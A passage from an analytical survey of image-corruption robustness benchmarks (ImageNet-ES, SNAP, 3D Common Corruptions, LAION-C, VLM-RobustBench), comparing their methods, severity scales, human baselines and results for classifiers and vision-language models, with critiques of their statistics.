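| The same, with simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, with colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Half originals, half real photographs of the screen | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Half and half, with all the digital changes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

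Each kind of training helped mainly on tests that resembled it. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points over simple colour changes but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3 points. Training with real photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points over the first row but barely changed it on ImageNet-C.

The experiment is small, though. It used only 1,000 original pictures, the scores have no error bars, and a difference of 1.3 points could easily be chance. The paper also tested a ready-made ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which beat the ordinary one by 11.2 points over the 27 settings. But Baek and colleagues list that network as trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the extra data may explain the gain. The fine-tuning results are a good reason to doubt that digital training carries over to real cameras, but they are not conclusive.

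### Vision-language classifiers and the choice of camera settings

Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, ran CLIP on both datasets. Its accuracy was 87.6% on the original pictures but, with automatic exposure, fell to 49.0% on the screen and 37.7% on prints. They also tried seven methods that adapt CLIP to each test image by comparing several altered copies of it. The best reached 58.2% on the screen and 41.7% on prints. Adding copies with different hue, saturation and brightness to imitate other exposures made all seven methods worse on the screen and hardly changed their results on prints.

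Im and colleagues argue that an overexposed or underexposed photograph has lost information that no later change to the file can restore. Taking better photographs helped far more. Lens, a program from Baek and colleagues' 2025 study, takes all 27 photographs and keeps the one for which the classifier is most confident. It raised CLIP's accuracy to 82.5% on the screen and 61.1% on prints. Im and colleagues had a version of CLIP vote over the five photographs that the network rated most similar to ordinary ImageNet images, which gave 87.9% on the screen and 67.3% on prints.

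These comparisons favour the new methods because the new methods use 27 photographs and the others use one. The reported capture time of 2.41 seconds also equals the total time the shutter is open, so it seems to leave out the time needed to change settings. Still, the gains are large enough to show that much of the loss comes from the exposure.

In the same study, printing the images instead of showing them on a screen affected accuracy much more than the arrangement of the lamps did, although the method can compensate for dim light by choosing a brighter setting. In one version of the voting test, with the lamps set the same way, accuracy was 82.4% on the screen and 63.2% on prints. Across the six lighting arrangements, accuracy on prints varied only between 63.0% and 65.3%.

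CLIP was used here to pick a category name, so the results don't show how a model that answers questions in text would cope.

### Real objects on a table

A print has no depth, so moving a lamp doesn't move the shadows inside the picture. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, avoided this problem by photographing real objects, such as backpacks, cups and keyboards, in a blacked-out room. They arranged 100 scenes from ten categories and lit each at two levels, comparable to an overcast day and twilight. For each scene and light level, they used every combination of 18 shutter speeds, seven ISO values and five apertures. After they discarded photographs that were more than 95% black or white, 37,558 remained.

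SNAP also measures severity in a physical unit, the photographic stop. One stop less exposure means half as much light. Kotseruba and Tsotsos sort their photographs by the number of stops above or below the best exposure. Accuracy peaked within about two stops of the best exposure and fell on both sides, more steeply for dark photographs than for bright ones. Stops are much easier to interpret than "level 3", at least for a single kind of change.

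Only two of the 23 image classifiers, both versions of CLIP, scored about as well on SNAP as on ImageNet. The others scored 10 to 50 points lower, and exposure and the age of ImageNet's pictures both contributed. Most of those pictures date from before 2009, and classifiers trained on them often failed to recognise modern phones. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also tested 13 vision-language models and 43 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. The models were less accurate than the people even on well-exposed photographs.

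### Fog, focus and motion that depend on distance

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) starts from a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to the visible surface at every pixel. With this map, software can account for distance when imitating several effects that ImageNet-C applies without regard to it.

Their fog follows a standard formula from optics. If d is the distance to the object and β the thickness of the fog, then

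- t = e^(−βd), the share of the object's light that reaches the camera
- foggy brightness = t × clean brightness + (1 − t) × brightness of the fog

Suppose a dark dog has a brightness of 0.2, the fog has a brightness of 0.9, and β is 0.1 per metre. At a distance of 2 metres, t is 0.82 and the dog's brightness becomes 0.33, so it still stands out clearly. At 20 metres, t is 0.14 and its brightness becomes 0.81, so it almost disappears. ImageNet-C's fog would cover the dog about equally at both distances, because the program doesn't use depth.

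For focus blur, the software splits the scene into layers by distance and picks one region to keep sharp. It blurs each layer according to its distance from that region, then recombines the layers. In a portrait, the face can stay sharp while the trees behind it blur, whereas ImageNet-C's defocus blur applies the same disc-shaped blur to both.

Camera motion takes more steps to simulate. The software turns the photograph and its depth map into a cloud of coloured points in space and moves a virtual camera along a short path. It renders a view from each position, fills in areas the original photograph didn't show, and combines the views into one blurred image. If the camera moves sideways, a point 1 metre away shifts ten times as far across the image as a point 10 metres away, so near objects blur more.

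The full set has 20 corruptions. Some, such as new shadows and changes of viewpoint, need a complete 3D model of the scene. Fog and focus blur need only a depth map, which a program can estimate from an ordinary photograph. Kar and colleagues used estimated depth maps to apply some of their corruptions to ImageNet.

*3D Common Corruptions* aligns its severity levels with ImageNet-C's by matching the average similarity between damaged and original images at each level, measured with a standard index. This makes the amount of visible change comparable, but not necessarily the difficulty, as the smoke and dust in *AegisBench* showed.

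### How realistic the computed versions are

The most direct check would be to photograph scenes with real focus blur and compare a model's errors on them with its errors on computed blur. Such labelled photographs are scarce and expensive, so Kar and colleagues instead compared their focus blur with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program. They applied both to 200 images and measured a network's errors in estimating which way each surface faces. The errors under the two blurs had a correlation of 0.80. Errors under flat defocus blur and noise correlated less well with those under the After Effects blur, so the agreement isn't only due to some scenes being harder than others. But After Effects also computes its blur, so the correlation can't show that either program matches a real lens.

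A second check compared estimated depth with true depth on 1,280 corrupted images of scenes with known depth. The network's errors with the two kinds of depth correlated at 0.79, so estimated depth seems adequate for comparing models, though less so for judging a single image.

On ImageNet, models showed broadly the same trends under flat and depth-based corruptions, with some exceptions. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix improved results much more on ImageNet-C than on the 3D version. This agrees with the fine-tuning experiment on ImageNet-ES and suggests that some of the progress on ImageNet-C is specific to that benchmark's corruptions.

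Training on 3D corruptions gave mixed results. Kar and colleagues again tested networks that predict the direction of surfaces, comparing one trained on flat corruptions with one trained on both flat and 3D corruptions. Adding 3D corruptions lowered the error on After Effects images by 24% and on 3D corruptions by 9%, but the average error on a collection of ordinary photographs from the web rose slightly, from 23.7 to 24.7 degrees. The collection has few labelled points per image, so the rise could be noise, but there is no sign here that the 3D training helped with ordinary photographs.

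### Viewpoint from rendered objects

A depth map of a chair's front does not include its back, so Kar and colleagues can change the camera's position only in scenes for which they have a complete 3D scan. The camera in ImageNet-ES never moves. The photographed sequences of 2005 did vary the viewpoint, but only for flat surfaces. ObjectNet shows objects in many positions, but it has no matched photographs that differ only in viewpoint.

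With a 3D computer model of an object, rendering software can place a virtual camera at a chosen angle, height and distance, compute the image, and then move the camera by a set amount. The label and object stay the same, and the designer can also keep the lighting and background fixed. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) uses household objects with 72 views each, one every 5 degrees, for a total of 590,400 images. But its camera height and lighting also vary, so a difference between two views may not be due to the angle alone.

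Labels can be a problem even with perfect geometry. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) began with 46,207 objects from a public collection in which some categories are nearly identical. The researchers removed an object if a classifier got fewer than 10% of its views right or did not clearly favour one answer, which left 14,789 objects. This filter removes bad labels but also correctly labelled objects that are hard to recognise, so the remaining test is probably too easy. The researchers also avoided views exactly aligned with the object because these can hide its shape. For example, a laptop seen exactly from the side is little more than a line.

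*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares how well networks handle viewpoint changes of different sizes. CLIP and the three generations of DINO did consistently better than the other networks. SigLIP 2 got much worse at extreme angles, and TIPS did worst. DINOv3 was generally the best, but at extreme angles it was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands, which an average over all objects would have hidden. SigLIP 2 also did worse than DINOv3 on ImageNet-C, so the image-quality and viewpoint tests rank these two models in the same order.

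Robotics researchers use rendering to measure success at exact camera angles. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), a simulated camera moves around a robot from −90 to 90 degrees in steps of 5 degrees. The robot's controller, a model that turns images and instructions into movements, completed 28.4% of its tasks from camera positions not seen in training. A method for handling new viewpoints raised this to 38.4%. Since the method targets viewpoint, at least some of the failures probably came from the camera's position. *G³VLA* (2026) tested a similar idea with simulated and physical cameras. It improved results on all eight new simulated viewpoints, but with physical cameras the gains varied with the task and the underlying model.

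Vision-language models also have trouble with viewpoint. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests whether they can judge from images how far a task has progressed. Most models did substantially worse when the images came from different viewpoints, and small and medium-sized models lost the most. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024) reported that most of 13 vision-language models scored below 50% on 215 images of objects in unusual positions. A program had searched for positions that cause errors, so this result is closer to a worst case than to an average. The models tested are also now old.

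### Realism, cost and control

Each method gives exact control over some things and leaves others out:

| Method | What researchers can set exactly | Main gap in realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of a screen or print | Lamps and camera settings | No depth or movement | A room, a camera and many hours per dataset |
| Photographs of real objects | Lamps and camera settings | Few objects, plain background | 40 to 60 minutes per scene and light in SNAP |
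| Flat computed corruptions | Type and strength | Ignores distance and lost light | 0.54 seconds for 128 images (defocus blur) |
| Depth-based corruptions | Strength, point of focus, camera path | Errors in the depth map | 0.87 seconds for 128 images (focus blur) |
| Rendered objects | Angle, distance, light and background | Artificial surfaces and scenes | A labelled 3D model of every object |

Photographing scenes takes much longer than altering images in software. At the stated pace, the 100 scenes in SNAP took between 133 and 200 hours to photograph. In ImageNet-ES, the planned pauses between settings, lights and pictures add up to about 20 hours for the test set alone. Given depth maps, Kar and colleagues' software could add focus blur to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in about six minutes on one graphics processor. Photographed benchmarks therefore tend to have few scenes, and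 taking more photographs of the same 1,000 pictures does little to show how results would vary with other pictures.

Precise camera settings are also less useful when one setting changes several properties of the image. A photographer can set the ISO to exactly 16,000, but this makes the photograph both brighter and noisier, and the amount of noise depends on the camera. Software can add noise without changing the brightness, so computed corruptions are better for finding out why a model fails. To estimate how often it will fail with a particular camera, it is better to use photographs.

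For exposure, real photographs seem worth the effort, because editing a finished image can't recover light that the sensor never recorded. For fog and focus blur, depth-based software is a reasonable substitute and hardly slower than the flat version, but it still needs checking against real lenses and weather. Rendering is the only practical way to test thousands of objects at exact angles. A smaller set of real photographs can then show whether the models rank the same way. *Not all Views are Created Equal* includes such a set, with 1.5 million images from videos that people took while walking around everyday objects. The background in those videos changes with the angle, so they are more realistic than the renderings but less controlled.

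## LAION-C: what to test when training data already contains the corruptions

Most classifiers in 2019 had been trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, so blur was new to them. Blurred, grainy and heavily compressed pictures are easy to find in the web collection LAION, so these corruptions no longer test how a model trained on it performs on unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues therefore built LAION-C from six corruptions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web.

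Web data made this problem much bigger, but a smaller version of it had already affected classifiers trained only on ImageNet.

### Training that resembles the test

The rule against training on ImageNet-C's corruptions does not fully prevent exposure to them, as Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several classifiers, each with one kind of augmentation (a random change to the training images), and tested them on motion blur, which was not among the augmentations. Classifiers trained with geometric changes did much better than one trained on clean images, while colour changes didn't help. The training method overlays several altered copies of a picture, and slightly shifted copies overlaid this way look like a blur.

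To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues used a trained network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. They described a transformation t by its average effect on these features:

f(t) = average over images x of [features of t(x) − features of x]

The "minimal sample distance" between a training method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average f to the closest f among 100,000 transformations that the training method produces. It uses the closest one because a few similar training examples seem to be enough to keep error low. When a model was trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested on impulse noise, its error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise.

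They then tried 512 training methods, one for every combination of nine basic changes. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so training methods that came closer to a corruption usually led to fewer errors on it.

This suggested that some of the progress on ImageNet-C would disappear on other corruptions. To check, the team wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C's as a new test set, ImageNet-C-bar. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors on it as on ImageNet-C.

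| Training method for ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (pp) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost nearly all of its advantage. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix kept more than half, so the network had learned something more general from it. Five other models, whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, showed no consistent decline on the new set, so the new corruptions were not simply harder.

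Mintun and colleagues liken a benchmark's corruptions to a very small dataset of 15 items. They recommend tuning on some corruptions and keeping a dissimilar group for the final test.

### Six distortions for web-trained models

Nobody chooses which corruptions a web-trained model learns from, so they are hard to leave out. One solution is to filter the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* selects two large subsets of LAION that share no visual style with the matching test images, then trains CLIP models on them. Filtering gives a much cleaner test of generalisation, but it requires training new models and can't assess existing ones. Li and colleagues changed the test images instead.

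They call their six corruptions distortions, and each has five severity levels:

| Distortion | What the software does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Moves random regions sideways and shifts the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 224 columns | 60 columns |
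| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small pieces of other photographs | 100 pieces | 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the cells of a 14 × 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern | By 50 | By 150 to 255 |

(The article also describes the mosaic numbers as tiles per side, but level 5 is then unlikely to be the hardest.)

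The reference data are 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, with 273 in each of 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair. Applying six distortions at five levels each gives 131,040 images. With broad classes, people can be tested too, since few volunteers could sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The researchers manually removed ambiguous photographs, such as a dog with a ball.

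Li and colleagues chose this size so that a difference of 3 points between two models would be statistically significant. This is true when the models are compared on all 4,368 photographs under one distortion at one level, where the margin of error for the difference is at most about 2 points. For a single class of 273 photographs, the margin is about 8 points, so comparisons within a class need more caution.

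### Setting the levels by performance

Li and colleagues tuned LAION-C's severity levels by performance, so that accuracy ranges from nearly perfect down to chance, which is about 6% with 16 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich may have set ImageNet-C's levels by eye.

LAION-C made level 5, the top level of each distortion, hard enough to reduce either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized vision model, to chance. For other models, level 5 of one distortion can therefore be much harder than level 5 of another. ViT-H, a larger model trained on LAION, got 56.6% right at level 5 of the luminance checkerboard but only 14.7% at level 5 of mosaic.

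A score near chance may also mean that the distortion has destroyed the information needed to answer. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on more than 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy at the highest level of the vertical-lines distortion rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so those images still contain enough information. On mosaic it rose only to 47.7%, and they suspect that the hardest mosaic and sticker images may be too difficult. The fine-tuned network may use cues that people can't see, so its success doesn't show that a person could recognise the object.

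Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put different distortions on one scale by using human accuracy alone. Their score applies the logit function to accuracies:

score = (average logit accuracy on distorted images − average logit accuracy on originals) / standard deviation of logit accuracy on originals

Suppose people average a logit accuracy of 2.9 on the originals (about 95%) and 1.4 under some blur (about 80%), with a standard deviation of 0.5. The blur scores (1.4 − 2.9) / 0.5 = −3. A level of noise that also scores −3 is equally hard for people. The scale is only as precise as the human data, and the existing dataset that Xu and colleagues used has just four people for each of its 65 combinations of distortion and level.

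Their hardest group contained the conditions in which people did no better than chance. They advise leaving these out when comparing the errors of people and models. LAION-C deliberately includes some such images. This allows it to measure performance above human level, but makes the comparison with people less informative.

### Are the distortions really new?

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is.

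The researchers searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas, and easily found similar images. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer new to these models, but the researchers don't report a similar search for LAION-C's own distortions. Some of those may well be online already, since photo mosaics are familiar and the researchers based their glitch code partly on a public program for making glitch images.

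LAION-C was also harder for the models than a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. Their ImageNet-C scores levelled off near the top, while their LAION-C scores were lower and varied more. But lower scores don't necessarily mean that the distortions were unfamiliar. The stickers hide about 66% of the object at level 1 and about 92% at level 5, which would make it hard to recognise even for a model trained on thousands of stickered pictures.

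The last comparison used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two image collections differ. A network turns every image into features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two collections, and the matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues give no distance for the undistorted photographs, so it isn't clear how much of either number comes from the distortions. ImageNet's photographs probably differ somewhat from LAION's even without them.

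FID also compares whole collections, so a few glitched pictures among hundreds of millions would barely affect it. In the experiment with impulse noise and motion blur, a small share of similar training images was enough to keep error low, and a distance between averages predicted error poorly. The three comparisons make it likely that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C, but they can't show that any one distortion is completely new.

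### How models and people did

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and two vision-language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested the vision-language models on a smaller sample of 48,000 distorted images and required them to answer with one of the 16 class names.

For comparison, 19 students took the test in a dark booth. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student classified 600 images, for a total of 11,400 answers. They practised on other distortions first and could earn a bonus for high accuracy.

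The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels. The two EVA models are large vision networks that learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images.

| | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| EVA-02 large | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 |
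| ViT-H | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |

The best models roughly matched the best people on the mosaic, glitched and vertical lines corruptions, and did far better on the other three. Li and colleagues describe this as a major change from a few years earlier, when people easily beat the models.

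The "best person" score of 55.2% combines results from several people, because each student saw only two of the six distortions. Each result is the best from a group of about six students and is based on about 300 images, so its margin of error is roughly 5 or 6 points. Chance could easily explain the 4-point human lead on mosaic, but not EVA giant's 41-point lead on shapes.

That lead may overstate how well the EVA models handle unexpected corruptions. Li and colleagues suggest that training models to fill in hidden parts of images may help them recognise covered objects. If so, the EVA models have practised something close to the shapes and stickers tests, and Mintun and colleagues described this problem of training that resembles the test. BEiT-v2, another network trained this way, fits the explanation only partly, because it scored 43.8% on stickers but 11.8% on shapes.

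The scores for these two distortions also need checking. The article gives ViT-H's averages as 64.4% on shapes and 24.6% on stickers, but the model's level-by-level scores in the same article average 12.3% on shapes and 45.4% on stickers.

LAION-C separates models more clearly than ImageNet-C, though perhaps by less than Li and colleagues report. They give a standard deviation of about 27 points across nine LAION-trained models, compared with about 10 on other test sets. But four LAION-trained models in their main results average between 36.4% and 57.3%, with a standard deviation of only about 10 points. The 27-point figure may therefore include differences between severity levels as well as between models.

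The two benchmarks also rank models fairly similarly. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both.

### Error consistency: do they fail on the same images?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a measure of this in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), called error consistency:

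κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated. If a person and a model are each right on 80% of images, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 84%, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

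On LAION-C, κ between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4 in the paper's main text and from 0.15 to 0.45 in its appendix. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. For example, a model may recognise a boat behind a layer of stickers from a few visible patches of background. When GPT-4o made mistakes on these images, it typically named something shown on the stickers.

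The conclusion is plausible, but κ is weak evidence for it when accuracies differ. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that a large gap in accuracy limits how high κ can be. On the luminance checkerboard, EVA giant was right on 97.2% of images and the average person on 53.1%. One must therefore be right and the other wrong on at least 44.1% of images, so agreement can't exceed 55.9%. The agreement expected by chance is 52.9%, which makes the highest possible κ (0.559 − 0.529) / 0.471, or about 0.06, so a low κ here mainly reflects the model's higher accuracy.

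Klein and his co-authors list LAION-C, which Klein also worked on, among the studies that gave no confidence intervals for κ. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and a human accuracy of around 75%. LAION-C has enough trials, but its average human accuracy is only 47%.

LAION-C also lacks a human baseline for κ, because only one person saw each image. Xu and colleagues analysed an older dataset in which several people had classified the same images, and found that people agreed with one another more than any model agreed with people. CLIP and BLIP, both trained on images and text, were the most consistently human-like models across levels of difficulty.

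### What artificial distortions leave out

Artificial distortions, such as covering a photograph with 1,200 stickers, are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, but they do not represent the conditions in which the model will be used. A company that wants its cameras to work in fog should test them in fog, even if its model has trained on thousands of foggy pictures, because that training is an advantage in actual use.

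Common corruptions are still useful for testing current models. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts ImageNet-C's corruptions to test models that answer in text. But these corruptions may be too easy to show which of these models are more robust. In *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025), changes such as blur and noise barely reduced vision-language models' accuracy on pictures of celebrities and words. Visual illusions reduced accuracy much more, especially for medium-sized models, and larger models were not always more robust.

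Li and colleagues present LAION-C as a proxy for unforeseen challenges. This works only if models that handle its mosaics and stickers also handle other unfamiliar changes. Results on ImageNet-C-bar give reason for doubt, because much of the robustness gained from augmentation did not carry over to dissimilar corruptions. A more direct check would compare LAION-C scores with accuracy on natural shifts, after accounting for clean accuracy, as Taori and colleagues did for older corruptions.

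The distortions may also become familiar to future models. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but the images and code are public, so future web collections could include them. Training on the distortions could raise scores substantially. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on them, its average accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%.

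## VLM-RobustBench: corrupted images for models that answer questions

In the LAION-C tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro only had to choose one of 16 object names. But people mostly use vision-language models to answer questions about images, and the wording of a question can reveal part of the answer. A model may therefore score well on badly damaged images because it hardly needs them. To address this, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) also tests every question without an image, and compares how much a corruption lowers the score with how much removing the image lowers it.

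### Models, questions and transformations

The benchmark covers eleven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. They have 4 to 30 billion parameters. The main results come from nine models that reply directly with the letter of their chosen answer. The other two are versions of Qwen3-VL that write out their reasoning first.

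The reference data come from two existing sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench tests perception and everyday reasoning, and MMMU-Pro has expert questions from 30 subjects with ten answer options each. To limit the cost, Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each set, which they report as 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro.

Of the 49 transformations, 42 have three severity levels, and the other seven, such as mirroring the image or inverting its colours, are either on or off. This makes 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings. Many of the corruptions also appear in ImageNet-C, but VLM-RobustBench adds others, such as rotation, covered areas, resizing, watermarks and text overlays. The wording of the questions and options never changes, and every model gets the same altered images.

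### How much of the score depends on the image

If a question asks for the colour of a fire engine, a model can answer "red" without looking. It can also rule out options that make no sense, or may have seen a similar question in training. Saxena and colleagues measure what the image adds, then express each loss as a share of it:

- visual gain = clean accuracy − accuracy without the image
- relative corruption error (RCE) = drop in accuracy / visual gain × 100%

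At an RCE of 100%, the damaged image is worth no more than no image at all. Above 100%, the model would do better without it. These are the results for the smallest Qwen model, Qwen3-VL-4B:

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.4% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy without the image | 40.2% | 24.4% |
| Visual gain | 48.2 pp | 7.1 pp |
| Largest drop in any setting | 26.3 pp | 7.4 pp |
| RCE for that drop | 55% | 104% |

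Random guessing among ten options would score 10% on MMMU-Pro, so the text alone helps the model a lot, and the image adds only 7.1 points. The drop of 7.4 points therefore cancels the image's entire contribution, even though it is much smaller than the drop of 26.3 points. Averaged over the nine models, visual gain is 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

The gain may be slightly too high, because a model that refuses to answer without an image gets no credit for what it could have guessed. Dividing by a small gain also makes RCE unstable, which is a bigger problem. Saxena and colleagues call the two settings above 100% "truly adversarial", but the excess amounts to very few questions. The published MMMU-Pro scores don't fit a total of 532 questions. One model scored 42.0%, but 223 correct answers out of 532 would be 41.9% and 224 would be 42.1%. All nine clean scores fit a total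 of 324. On that total, Qwen3-VL-4B got 102 questions right with the clean image, 79 with no image and 78 with the most harmful transformation, so the "adversarial" effect is a single question.

The same model has an average RCE of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, which means that its accuracy rose under the average transformation, by half a point, or fewer than two questions. Saxena and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model hardly uses the images. But all 133 comparisons use the same clean score, so if that score were two questions too low by chance, nearly every transformation would seem to help a little.

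RCE is most useful alongside the plain drop in accuracy. Gemma 3 lost about the same number of points on average on MMBench (2.8) and MMMU-Pro (2.6), but its average RCE was 6.4% on MMBench and 24.2% on MMMU-Pro. The plain drop shows how many more answers will be wrong, while RCE shows how well the model can still use the images.

A model can also look robust because its answers use little of the visual information it has encoded. *Response Wide Shut?*, a 2025 study of basic vision-language abilities, found that corruptions had less effect on models' answers than on their internal representations of the image. Even when the image was clean, much of the visual information never reached the answers, so corruption had less to remove.

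### Which transformations did the most harm

The table shows the average drop on MMBench, in percentage points, for the three Qwen and three InternVL models that answer directly.

| Transformation | Qwen, low | Qwen, middle | Qwen, high | InternVL, low | InternVL, middle | InternVL, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement ("upsample") | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
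| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The strongest enlargement lowered each of the nine models' MMBench scores more than any other setting, by 26 to 34 points. At low severity, the loss was at most 1 point for 304 of the 378 combinations of model and transformation.

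Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suspect the cause is that these models process an image by first cutting it into small square patches. Warping or scrambling the detail inside a patch makes it unlike the patches the model was trained on, while noise and compression leave the layout intact.

This is plausible, but "spatially fragile" is broader than the evidence. Rotation by up to 30 degrees, shearing and changes of perspective are also spatial, yet none is among the five most harmful transformations on MMBench for any model at any level. The models seem to be more vulnerable to local distortion than to geometric changes in general.

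The result for enlargement is also hard to interpret. Making an image six times larger removes nothing from it, yet this lowered the Qwen models' scores by 28.7 points. Shrinking an image to 15% of its size, which does remove detail, lowered them by only 4.9. Saxena and colleagues don't explain what happens to the image after they enlarge it. If the software crops it back to its original size, only 1/36 of the scene remains and many questions become impossible to answer. The drop would then come from missing content, and training on resized images, which they recommend, wouldn't fix it.

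### What is left of a single severity scale

On average over the nine models, the mildest glass blur lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while the strongest darkening, which leaves each pixel at a tenth of its brightness, lowered them by only 1.6. A person would probably find the darkened image much harder to read than the blurred one. A separate breakdown gives a drop of 4.0 points for the Qwen models under the same darkening, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 1.6 but is still well below their drop of 7.0 under mild glass blur.

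As in ImageNet-C, the same severity label means different things for different transformations, partly because of how the levels were set. The strongest JPEG compression and the strongest Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench both fall between the two mildest levels of ImageNet-C. A loss of 0.3 points under "high" compression is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle severe compression.

Glass blur even gets easier for the models as its level rises. The likely cause is the transformation. In ImageNet-C, the program blurs the image, swaps neighbouring pixels at random and blurs it again. Saxena and colleagues list only the width of the blur as increasing with severity. If the amount of swapping stays the same, a wider blur smooths over the scrambled pixels, and the "low" level leaves the roughest image. The result would then come from wrongly ordered levels rather than from strange behaviour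 by the models.

Within most transformations, higher severity still usually causes larger losses. Average RCE on MMBench rises from 1.6% at the low level to 4.0% and 9.7% at the next two levels. *MedQ-Deg* (2026), which tests models on degraded medical images, also found that losses grew with severity. Many of the models it tested lost little performance at the first level but dropped sharply at the second.

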